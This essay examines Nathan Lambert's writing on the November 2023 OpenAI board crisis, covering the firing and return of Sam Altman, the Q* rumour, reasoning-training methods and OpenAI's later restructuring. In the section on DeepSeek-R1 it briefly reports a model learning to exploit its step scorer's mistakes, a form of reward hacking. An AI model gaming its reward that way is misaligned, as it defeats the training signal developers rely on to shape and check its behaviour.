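# Nathan Lambert on the November 2023 OpenAI Board Crisis

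## The firing, the return and what Lambert wrote

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days, almost the entire staff had threatened to leave, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who removed him had lost their seats. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, discussed the crisis in two newsletter posts and a podcast episode around that week, commenting both before anyone knew who would run OpenAI and after Altman returned. The only later piece is an essay from autumn 2024, which discusses the crisis briefly. Little of the writing concerns who was right in the board dispute.

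### A charity in control of a company

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated aim, quoted in O'Brien's *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (2023), was to advance AI for everyone's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". But the research needed far more money than a charity could raise, so in 2019 the founders created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit, according to Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*. (O'Brien dates the change to 2018.) Investors in the company could earn up to a hundred times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Nearly all the staff moved to the new company.

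Microsoft became the main backer, with some $10 billion in cash and computing credits, and took a minority stake but got no board seat. The charity controlled a for-profit company, which controlled OpenAI Global LLC, the company in which Microsoft held its stake. The charity's board could dismiss the chief executive of the business, and it answered to the charity's mission, not to shareholders. That mission was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

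The directors also had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point, according to OpenAI's own account of its structure, quoted by Goldman (2024). On paper, a handful of people could cut the company's largest financier off from its most valuable product. OpenAI kept this arrangement until its restructuring in 2025.

Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI, namely Altman, Greg Brockman, the chairman and president, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Three other directors had left earlier in the year, and those who remained could not agree on successors. Willison, in *Before Altman’s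 Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, summarises a press report of quarrels that had gone on for more than a year. The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. With the board down to six, Sutskever and the three outside directors were enough to form that majority.

Journalists had already linked the three outsiders to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. EA is also a major source of money and staff for the AI safety movement, the researchers, funders and advocates who hold that advanced AI needs stronger controls than earlier technologies did. Shortly before the crisis, an OpenAI spokesperson rejected the link, saying "None of our board members are effective altruists" in an article reproduced in Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI’s board will decide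 when humanity has reached AGI*. The same article records older ties between the company and the movement, including a $30 million grant in 2017 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by EA donors.

### 17 to 22 November 2023

At noon on the Friday, Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was fired. OpenAI announced it soon afterwards. The company said a review had found that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications" with the board, which had hindered the directors in doing their job. O'Brien reported the next day that OpenAI had declined to say what Altman had been less than candid about. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as president. He quit within hours, and three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander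 Mądry and Szymon Sidor, left with him.

Microsoft, which had received little notice of the firing, pressed for Altman's return over the weekend, as did other investors. By Saturday the directors were discussing it. According to press reports, they agreed in principle to resign and let him back, then missed the deadline. On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati wanted to rehire them both. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

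Nadella responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft "to lead a new advanced AI research team", as quoted in Digiday's *OpenAI’s upheaval raises new questions about the industry’s generative AI players*. This gave OpenAI's other employees somewhere to go. On Monday 20 November, 745 of the company's 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board did. Sutskever also publicly apologised for his part in the firing, so the four directors behind it no longer formed a majority. Shear threatened to step down unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

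The two sides settled on the night of 21 November, and most accounts date Altman's return to the 22nd. He came back as chief executive with a new interim board: Bret Taylor, formerly of the software company Salesforce, as chairman; the economist Lawrence Summers; and D'Angelo, the only previous director to keep a seat. Under the compromise, neither Altman nor Brockman regained his board seat, and Altman accepted an investigation of his conduct. The law firm WilmerHale finished that investigation in March 2024 and found that his behaviour "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board alongside three new directors.

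### Nathan Lambert

Lambert came to language models indirectly. He entered the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2017 to study tiny electromechanical devices and decided on arrival to work on AI instead. He asked well-known AI professors there to supervise him, but they declined. He found another adviser, finished his doctorate in 2022 and in May of that year joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes AI models. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, where he tells this story, he says he wasted his time there until ChatGPT came out. He then wrote a widely shared blog post about the training method behind ChatGPT, and Hugging Face had him build a team around the subject.

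The method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. In *Interconnects*, Lambert breaks the classic version from 2022 into three steps. Developers first train the model to imitate answers that people have written. Next they ask people to compare two or more answers, and use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Finally they use reinforcement learning to adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. OpenAI had made its name with this technique, and Lambert was trying to reproduce it in public, so he was close to the company's technical work although he did not work there.

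Lambert changed employers less than seven weeks before the board acted, joining the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, in October 2023. There he worked on the Tülu and Olmo language models and came to lead their post-training, the stage that uses RLHF and similar methods. He left in June 2026 and is now executive director of Trillium Labs, a nonprofit for open research on the most advanced AI. He announced its launch in Interconnects on 2 October 2026.

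All these jobs have involved what Lambert calls openness: building AI so that outsiders can inspect, use and study it, through published weights, data, code or methods. The best-known product of openness in 2023 was Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. OpenAI sold access to its leading models but kept their parameters private. Lambert's old and new employers both favored openness, so he had a stake in the contest when he described OpenAI's troubles as an opportunity. He has since taken on paid advisory work, from June 2026, for Arcee AI, which builds open-weight models, and for Mercor, according to the disclosures in Interconnects' *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*.

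Interconnects began as a hobby and became a weekly commitment soon after ChatGPT's release. By mid-2026 it had more than 70,000 subscribers, and Lambert says many of them are researchers at the large AI companies. In autumn 2023 he added a podcast, The Retort, with Thomas Krendl Gilbert, an AI ethicist. Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harms that existing systems cause, and they often had poor relations with the AI safety movement. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the hosts wanted a space where people "don't need to be just on the side of safety or ethics", and promised episodes on where both groups were misleading people. He came to the OpenAI crisis as an outsider to the AI safety movement, but this evidence suggests he had not already decided against it.

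### The pieces, and what was known when he wrote them

The earliest piece is Interconnects' *OpenAI's shakeup and opportunity for the rest of us*. It is undated, but Lambert probably wrote it over the weekend of 18 and 19 November. He says he is writing during the discussions about Altman's return, calls the firing something that "may be temporary", and says that Brockman quit and is "maybe" rejoining. He doesn't mention Shear, the jobs at Microsoft or the staff letter, and he would very likely have mentioned at least one of them if he had been writing after Monday morning. He may have published the piece a little later, because he treated the next one, from Friday 24 November, as the following week's post brought forward.

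At that point the public had one sentence of explanation from the board and many rumours, which Lambert did not try to settle. He wrote that he was "not really going to comment on the obvious political jousting", and he took no position on whether the dismissal was right. He had friends at OpenAI, was with some of its employees when the news broke, and ended the main text by wishing them well. A journalist had previously interviewed him for an article on the company's unusual structure, which he listed as further reading at the end of the post.

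The boardroom fight was over by the time of Lambert's second post. On 22 November, Reuters reported that OpenAI had acknowledged to its staff a project named Q*, which some people there thought might be a breakthrough on the way to AGI. The evidence was thin, since the system could solve mathematics problems only at the level of grade-school students, and needed a lot of computing power to do so. Other press coverage tied the project to Altman's dismissal. "The Q* hypothesis" (Lambert, 2023), published two days after the Reuters report as an "emergency special", tried to infer the method from the project's name and from published papers. The post is technical and much closer to Lambert's own field than the first one. When he mentions the AI safety movement's worry that models might come to improve themselves, he adds that he is "not an expert".

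That same week, he and Gilbert discussed the affair on The Retort, in the episode "Q* and OpenAI's Strange Loop". In the episode notes, they promise a breakdown of recent events and live reactions to the Q* news, and joke that nobody can be trusted, from chief executives to rogue AIs. The notes link to both newsletter posts, and the Q* post links back to the episode, so the three together form his response to that week.

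Lambert wrote the last piece, Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, ten months later, soon after Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The debate over the bill, which concerned the safe development of advanced AI models, had exposed rifts among AI researchers, companies and policymakers (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). At the time, OpenAI was still raising about $7 billion at a valuation of $150 billion. In the piece, Lambert defines "AI Safety" as a philosophy whose first principle is that "AI is different", so that people cannot treat it as they treated earlier technologies and must plan further ahead, under stronger controls.

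Lambert knew much more by then. The WilmerHale investigation had ended, and Toner had given her own account of why the board acted. Jan Leike, who had led the OpenAI team working on the control of future, more powerful systems, had resigned after disagreements with the company's leadership, and several other prominent people had also left. News outlets were reporting that OpenAI planned to remove the nonprofit's control and give Altman shares. The essay is about these departures and plans, along with the veto. Lambert mentions the firing in only part of one sentence, which refers to the tumult the previous November over Altman's "candor", a word he puts in quotation marks.

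## How he explained the crisis: a clash of cultures, not a dangerous discovery

Lambert explained the crisis in three sentences near the end of his first post. He wrote that OpenAI had run on a "culty environment of research and engineering", and that some people there now wanted to build the next big technology company, through ChatGPT or another platform. He named only Greg Brockman. Lambert "had actually heard" before the crisis that Brockman cared more about this goal than others did, and he wrote in Interconnects that events now supported the rumour. He thought the conflict extended from low-level employees through the founders to the board.

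He offered two more pieces of minor evidence for this view. By his figure, the median employee had joined only in April 2023, so he doubted that the old culture could hold together much longer. He also included in his reading list remarks that one of the outside directors had made before the crisis about why OpenAI could not become a big technology company.

Much of the press gave a slightly different explanation, describing the crisis as a conflict between caution and profit. In *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, Willison thought that reporting in The Atlantic strongly supported this explanation, because it described deep disagreement among the staff over whether to rush products to market or move carefully and do safety research. Lambert did not write that the researchers were the cautious side. He also didn't say which side Altman was on, which is an odd omission from an explanation of Altman's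 dismissal.

Little has come out since to confirm the rumour about Brockman. In *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, Heath quotes a 2025 deposition in which a lawyer asked Brockman about a diary entry that read, "Financially, what will take me to 1 billion?" Brockman answered that the mission came first and that reaching a billion dollars was a secondary motive. Wanting a personal fortune doesn't show that he wanted to run a technology giant.

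The claim about junior staff is hard to test too. If the split had reached them, one would expect some to side with the board, yet nearly every employee signed the letter against it. But employees could sign without agreeing with Altman. Sutskever signed, and later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. The staff also had a lot of money at stake. While Microsoft was discussing whether to hire most of them, OpenAI's chief operating officer estimated that paying them for their shares would cost at least $25 billion.

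### What the directors said under oath

The board's own explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid". The public heard few examples until May 2024, when Helen Toner gave four on the podcast The TED AI Show:

- The directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT.
- Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while he presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company.
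- On several occasions he gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not judge how well these worked.
- In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that praised the safety approach of Anthropic, a rival company, over OpenAI's. Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board.

Hetzner (2024) reports in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that the directors were already talking seriously about firing Altman by the time of the last incident.

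The ChatGPT example is weaker than it sounds, because people inside OpenAI had treated the release as a "low-key research preview" and developers had been able to use the underlying model for months. Still, Robertson, Lopatto and Field report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, later testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about not being told of the release beforehand.

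Zilis was a witness in Musk v. Altman, in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the charitable mission he had funded. Lawyers questioned most of the main figures under oath in 2025, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

Sutskever was the most useful witness because he had written down his reasons before the firing. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from 1 October 2025, the outside directors asked him for supporting screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed. He did not send Altman the memo because he expected him to "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". He also sent the board a similar memo criticising Brockman. That memo is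 not public, so outsiders cannot check whether Sutskever complained in it of the ambitions Lambert had heard about.

Tasha McCauley, another of the outside directors, confirmed six incidents behind the decision, in testimony that Heath also prints. Three involved the joint safety board that reviewed new models:

- Altman said that this board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 in India had gone ahead without its review.
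- He said the legal department had told him that GPT-4 Turbo did not need its review.

The other incidents were Altman's silence before ChatGPT's release, his slowness in adding an AI safety expert to the board, and a false report that McCauley wanted Toner to leave. The lawyer worded this list, and McCauley mostly just agreed to it. Toner gave overlapping reasons in a video deposition. She spoke of Altman's honesty, his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of board processes, and complaints from two of his senior managers, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*.

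Mira Murati, the former technology chief, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). She had still wanted him back in November 2023 because she thought the company might fall apart and didn't trust the board's process.

These witnesses agree, but they are not fully independent. Sutskever said that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. He did not check her accounts with several of the people they concerned, and said it "didn't occur" to him to do so. He admitted that, in hindsight, he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

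Altman rejected this whole account at the trial. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, because Musk had sued too late. Neither made findings on the substance of Musk's allegations, as PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* explains.

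### The letter about Q*

A more dramatic explanation was already circulating. Two unnamed people told Reuters that, before the firing, several OpenAI researchers had written to the board to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The sources linked the letter to Q*. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) describes the letter as only one item on a longer list of grievances, which included selling advances before anyone understood their consequences. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the staff who wrote it did not respond to requests for comment.

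One source told Reuters that OpenAI's message to staff had acknowledged both the letter and the project. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed this, saying Murati had told employees what the media reports were about without commenting on their accuracy. The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023) includes that statement and cites a source who said that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the firing.

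Other reporters heard much the same. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* says the board never got a letter about Q*. Two people familiar with the directors' thinking told The Messenger that it was unclear whether anyone had written one, according to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023). Toner also later disputed that a technical advance had frightened the board. Neither Sutskever nor the lawyers mention Q* in the part of his deposition about the memo.

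There is also reason to doubt that Q* alarmed the board into acting, because two of the people who knew it best sided against the board. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* names Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor as the researchers behind Q*, which built on Sutskever's work. Both resigned alongside Brockman and came back when Altman did. Others in the company may still have been worried, and Platformer cites a report in The Information that some staff had concerns about safeguards.

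### What Lambert thought Q* was

After considering what Q* might be, Lambert concluded that it was probably "much smaller of a leap than people believe". He did not take a position on whether it had led to Altman's firing.

Lambert started from the name Q*. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, a Q-value is the total reward the program can expect after taking a particular action. A* is a classic algorithm for finding the best route through a network. He first guessed that Q* loosely combined the two, an idea he called a "tin hat theory". AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, searched through possible moves, but a language model writes text and has no obvious equivalent to search through. He considered using turns of a conversation but gave that up because each new turn needs a reply from a person or some stand-in.

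His answer was steps of reasoning. A model's solution to a math problem divides naturally into steps. In tree-of-thoughts prompting, the model proposes several possible next steps, then several continuations of each, producing many branching solutions. A second model, called a process reward model, scores every step. Developers then train the first model on the scored paths, making it more likely to write steps that score well.

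Lambert expected them to do this last part by offline reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from stored solutions without having to write new ones during training.

This differs most from ordinary RLHF in its scoring. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model gives a whole answer one number. The equivalent in work on reasoning is an outcome reward model, which estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. A process reward model takes the problem and the steps so far, and estimates the probability that the next step is correct. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines both.

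As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that one solution has steps scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, and another has four steps at 0.8. If the steps' chances of being correct are independent, multiplying them gives the chance that the whole solution is sound:

- First solution: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.19
- Second solution: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

The second solution wins because the first has a step that is probably wrong. Lambert mentioned average scores, not products. Averages pick the same winner here, by 0.80 to 0.725, but they penalize a single bad step less. If the first solution's three good steps each scored a perfect 1.0, its average would rise to 0.825, enough to win, while its product would still be only 0.30.

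His main evidence that step scores work was an OpenAI paper from six months earlier, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues. They had a model write step-by-step solutions to competition mathematics problems and paid people to mark each step as correct, incorrect or neutral. They used the resulting labels, about 800,000 in all, to train a process reward model. For each test problem, the reward model scored 1,860 candidate solutions and chose the one whose step scores had the highest product. Its choice was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

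Those two reward models were trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller, fairer comparison. They trained every reward model on the same solutions, between 1 and 200 per problem, and changed only the kind of feedback. To avoid paying for more human labels, they used their large process reward model to provide the feedback. Reward models trained with feedback on steps did better than those trained with feedback on outcomes at every amount of data. This is partly because a model sometimes reaches the right answer by bad reasoning, and a check of the final answer rewards it anyway. Lightman and colleagues concede that their mathematics problems probably exaggerate this weakness.

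All these experiments tested how well a reward model could choose among finished solutions. None showed that its scores could train a better problem-solver, and Lambert's hypothesis depended on that being possible. He noted that most published work used process reward models only when answering questions, and wrote that the "true power" would come from training against them.

Even so, he thought the leap was small, because all the parts were public. Researchers had published tree-of-thoughts prompting, OpenAI had released its step labels, and RLHF tools could already train models on stored data. He had also heard rumours that OpenAI was using offline methods. The "vast computing resources" in the Reuters report fitted too, since OpenAI could have an AI model score every step instead of paying people. The hard part would be making it all work at scale, which he said was beyond his own experience.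 He accepted that this might not be Q*, but said it would still make "a fun experiment".

### How the hypothesis fared

The closest thing to a test of Lambert's hypothesis came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. People had been talking about Q* before the launch, and Lambert at first explained o1 by extending his hypothesis. He thought OpenAI had rewarded each reasoning step during training, and that o1 also used a checker to choose among possible next steps while answering.

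By December he was arguing the opposite. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* argues that OpenAI needed neither rewards for individual steps nor a tree of possible solutions. In this account, the model attempts a huge number of problems with checkable answers, and training reinforces whatever led to the right ones. The model searches only in the loose sense that it tries many things during training. He doubted that a model could reliably write one step at a time, branch and get each branch checked, because "language is messy".

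He also had evidence from his own work at Ai2. When his team trained a model on checkable answers for longer than was useful, it began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one solution, though nobody had rewarded it for checking. He still gave his older idea a small role, guessing that OpenAI might have used step rewards to create early training examples and that its models might correct reasoning that had ended in a wrong answer.

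In a talk that same month, *The State of Reasoning*, he said that most reasons for believing in step rewards or tree search came from earlier literature, not from anything OpenAI had shown. The same objection applies to his own November 2023 post.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published stronger evidence and, unlike OpenAI, described its methods. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained the model R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, simple rules checked the final answers and the format, and training favoured the better solutions. This training was enough to produce long chains of reasoning in which the model reconsidered its own work.

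The DeepSeek team had also tried both of Lambert's main ingredients, process reward models and tree search, and listed them as unsuccessful attempts. With process reward models, they found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a given step was correct. The model being trained also learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes, so they would have had to keep retraining the scorer. Tree search failed because a language model has vastly more possible continuations than a board game has moves. When the team limited the branching, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions, and they could not train a good enough scorer to guide it. They added that their failures didn't prove the methods unworkable.

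Lambert was therefore right that written-out reasoning, mathematics and large amounts of machine-generated text mattered, but wrong about much of the mechanism. R1-Zero learned from fresh attempts and did not need trees, step scores or stored data. However, o1 and R1 are later systems, and the demonstration that circulated inside OpenAI in autumn 2023 may have worked as he guessed.

The simpler method was also less promising when Lambert wrote. In *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, he cites several sources suggesting that this kind of training became viable only with models from about 2024 on. A weaker model seldom reaches a correct answer, so it learns little from having its answers checked.

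Research on step scores has continued. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned scorer with programmed checks, repeating the complaint that a learned scorer is opaque and open to gaming. *LeanPRM* (2026) keeps the learned scorer but takes its step labels from Lean, a program that checks proofs.

Lambert was right that the "smaller leap" needed no secret new principle. But he was describing the methods, and familiar methods can still have large effects. By December 2024 he was calling large-scale reinforcement learning potentially "a step-change in how language models are trained".

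### Which explanation the evidence favours

The board's account has the best support. Sutskever wrote down his complaints about Altman's honesty before the dismissal, and three of the four directors who voted for it later gave broadly matching reasons under oath. Their shared reliance on Murati weakens the case on some incidents, though Toner and McCauley also described their own dealings with Altman. The evidence is stronger on why the directors stopped trusting him than on whether they were right about every incident.

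Lambert's account of a culture clash is compatible with this and helps explain what the distrust was about. Several of McCauley's six incidents concerned product releases and the reviews that were supposed to precede them. Toner testified that when the directors discussed adding AI safety experts to the board, Altman generally proposed people from commercial start-ups instead. Yet she said in November 2023 that the board had not acted to slow OpenAI's work, and that its concern was whether it could supervise the company. A dispute over commercial ambition could have caused many of the same quarrels without leading to a dismissal.

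The Q* letter could in principle have added to the directors' worries, and Reuters never claimed more than that. But the people closest to the decision deny that it did, and no known document contradicts them.

The timing, which none of the three explanations accounts for, depended on who was on the board. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until a series of departures left a board majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

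## What he thought it meant for the AI safety movement

Lambert writes about "AI Safety" and doesn't name effective altruism (EA) in his first post or the 2024 essay, though many commentators took the crisis as a judgement on EA. The two movements overlap, but AI safety includes many people outside EA, so readers can't treat his opinion of one as an opinion of the other.

The notes for the November podcast episode on the crisis give no opinion of EA, and neither do the notes for two other episodes. In *Methods of Rationality in the Time of Hype*, released five weeks before the firing, he and Gilbert discussed the rationality movement, which has close ties to EA, and the "do's and don'ts of Sam Altman". For a December episode, *What I wish someone had told me*, they linked to a Politico article about RAND, a billionaire-backed think tank, and its role in President Biden's executive order on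 AI.

In November 2023, Lambert worried that the crisis would spoil his main criticism of AI Safety, which he called the "trust me bro" argument, because he expected critics to talk about boardroom politics instead. He argued in Interconnects that even a well-run company that cares about safety is unlikely to achieve it alone, because people have blind spots, and that outsiders who rely on its word should expect leaks and security holes. He thought the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic were so overworked that they would eventually miss something.

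### The argument over effective altruism

Others did blame EA. In *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, Roberts (2023) predicted that the affair would make the movement even less popular. Its reputation was already poor because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed a year earlier, and its founder, the prominent effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, turned out to have defrauded its customers. Roberts quotes Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, as writing that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had "torched $80B of value". ("Decel" is an insult for people who want to slow AI down.) But Roberts admitted that it was hard to know how much EA had contributed.

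Two of the directors, Toner and McCauley, had worked in the movement, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. The news site Semafor counted D'Angelo as a third director with "deep ties" to EA, and argued that the movement's inexperience and insularity had contributed to the botched firing.

Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* disputes this. Semafor's evidence about D'Angelo was that he had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Open Philanthropy, sat on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana, and had similar concerns about AI. On the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Toner's name appeared 87 times, McCauley's 24 times and D'Angelo's never. Two of the four directors who fired Altman had co-founded companies worth billions, so insularity and inexperience do not explain their mistakes well. The article still rejects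 OpenAI's statement that none of its directors were effective altruists.

The later testimony mostly supports Obsolete's side. Sutskever wrote the long memo against Altman, and even Roberts could not say whether Sutskever belonged to the movement. The directors' complaints about honesty and oversight don't depend on EA beliefs. EA may still have influenced who was on the board and how seriously they took the safety reviews.

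Some people in the AI safety movement thought the firing had done good. On 21 November, johnswentworth (2023) argued in *Dialogue on the Claim*, on the forum LessWrong, that it had reduced existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or its future. Altman and much of the staff seemed to be heading for Microsoft, where johnswentworth expected bureaucracy to slow them down. OpenAI, which was arguably leading the AI race, would then drop out, giving everyone more time to make AI safe.

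The other speaker in the dialogue doubted that Microsoft would slow Altman down, since it had let LinkedIn and GitHub run fairly independently. The speaker also thought the movement had lost trust it would need later. If safety researchers found a better but more expensive way to train AI, they would have to persuade companies and governments to use it, and people who remembered the unexplained firing might not listen. johnswentworth agreed that this could happen but thought it mattered far less than slowing the leading company.

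Altman was back at OpenAI within about a day. *Dialogue on the Claim* ends with a note added 36 hours later: "Well that model sure got downweighted quickly." Lambert had also expected a slowdown when he wrote that AI Safety regulation could wait. Altman's return did not weaken the argument about lost trust, because that argument did not depend on where he ended up.

### The capital argument

By autumn 2024, Lambert thought the movement's main problem was money. He does not set out his argument in Interconnects as formal steps, but it amounts to this:

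1. The next generation of models will require something like $100 billion.
2. A lab can raise that much only by looking normal to traditional investors, for example by going public, or by belonging to a big technology company that already has the money.
3. Both routes push a lab to behave like an ordinary company.
4. Labs' safety testing and priorities will therefore drift towards those of big technology companies, whatever their founders and staff believe.

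Lambert said labs were changing because of the cost of new models, "not because the culture has changed". Researchers could keep believing that AI needed special treatment and still fail to persuade their own companies.

Lambert's main example was OpenAI's superalignment team, Jan Leike's former team. OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Lambert thought OpenAI could have spared about that much for most of its history, but not after investment and competition had grown. He concluded from Leike's resignation that "capitalism and the drive to be a public company won".

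Lambert thought that OpenAI, the market leader, could "barely raise enough money" for its goals, even at a valuation of $150 billion. He therefore doubted that Anthropic or Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, could stay independent, and he expected other labs to sell themselves to larger companies. He regretted this because he thought one of the better outcomes would be for such labs to succeed independently.

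Lambert's main forecast was that the same tension would break out at Anthropic, which he thought was "inevitable." Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI in an earlier split and had said they did not want to contribute to an arms race. By 2024, many people thought the company had the best publicly available model. Lambert still found its culture more sensitive to safety than OpenAI's.

The third step is the weakest part of the argument. Investors have good reason to want ordinary shares and a board that can't wipe out their money over a weekend. But they don't necessarily want less safety testing, since a serious accident would cost them money too. So the argument is more convincing about who controls a lab than about how carefully the lab tests its models.

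### Nonprofit control as "variance"

Lambert considered OpenAI's nonprofit control one of the last things that could stop this drift. He wrote that it "added variance", citing the tumult over Altman, but that this variance might have been needed to create a transformative technology in a new way. This argument supports the board's power to act, but not its decision to fire Altman.

Variance here means the spread of possible outcomes. Suppose, using invented scores out of ten, that an ordinary company always produces a 5, while a company under nonprofit control is equally likely to produce a 9 or a 1. Both average 5, so variance alone is no advantage. Lambert argued that the predictable outcome was already bad, because very large for-profit companies governing AI would probably reproduce "most of the harms that we are used to on today's internet". If the ordinary company's score is therefore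 3 instead of 5, the gamble on nonprofit control looks much better, since it still averages 5.

He thought it "clearly problematic" that OpenAI could get away with its reported plan to end nonprofit control, and he expected regulations to change to prevent similar moves.

OpenAI formally proposed the change in December 2024. Under the plan, a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, would run the business, while a separate nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health care and education. New regulations were not needed to change the plan, because state attorneys general already oversaw charities. After pressure from those of Delaware and California, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge, and it completed a revised restructuring in October 2025. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*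 (2025) lists the powers and protections that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept:

- It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.

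On the day the deal closed, OpenAI's chairman summed this up as the nonprofit remaining "in control" (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the original 2024 plan, calls the result a substantial improvement on that plan but "a significant downgrade" from the old structure, in which the nonprofit controlled the management of the business (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025). On matters other than safety and security, the mission no longer has to come before profit. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. The nonprofit lost its right to govern AGI and its claim to all profits above the cap.

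In return, the Foundation received 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held slightly more, roughly 27%. The Foundation will receive more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain worried that this would encourage the nonprofit to favour speed when caution was better for the public.

The overlap between the two boards is probably a bigger problem. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and seven of them also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and a second director was to leave the company's board within a year. If the Foundation ever needs to overrule the company, most of its directors will be overruling a board they sit on. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory"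 in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The obvious counterexample is the board's firing of Altman in November 2023, which was reversed after five days.

The restructuring only partly fits Lambert's argument. OpenAI now has ordinary shares and no cap on profits, as he would have expected of a company that needed to attract investors. But two state officials preserved powers that the company had planned to take away, so the need for investment did not determine the whole outcome. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the whole restructuring to Altman's removal and return. If that is right, the board lost much of its power partly because it removed Altman.

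### Safety work under commercial pressure

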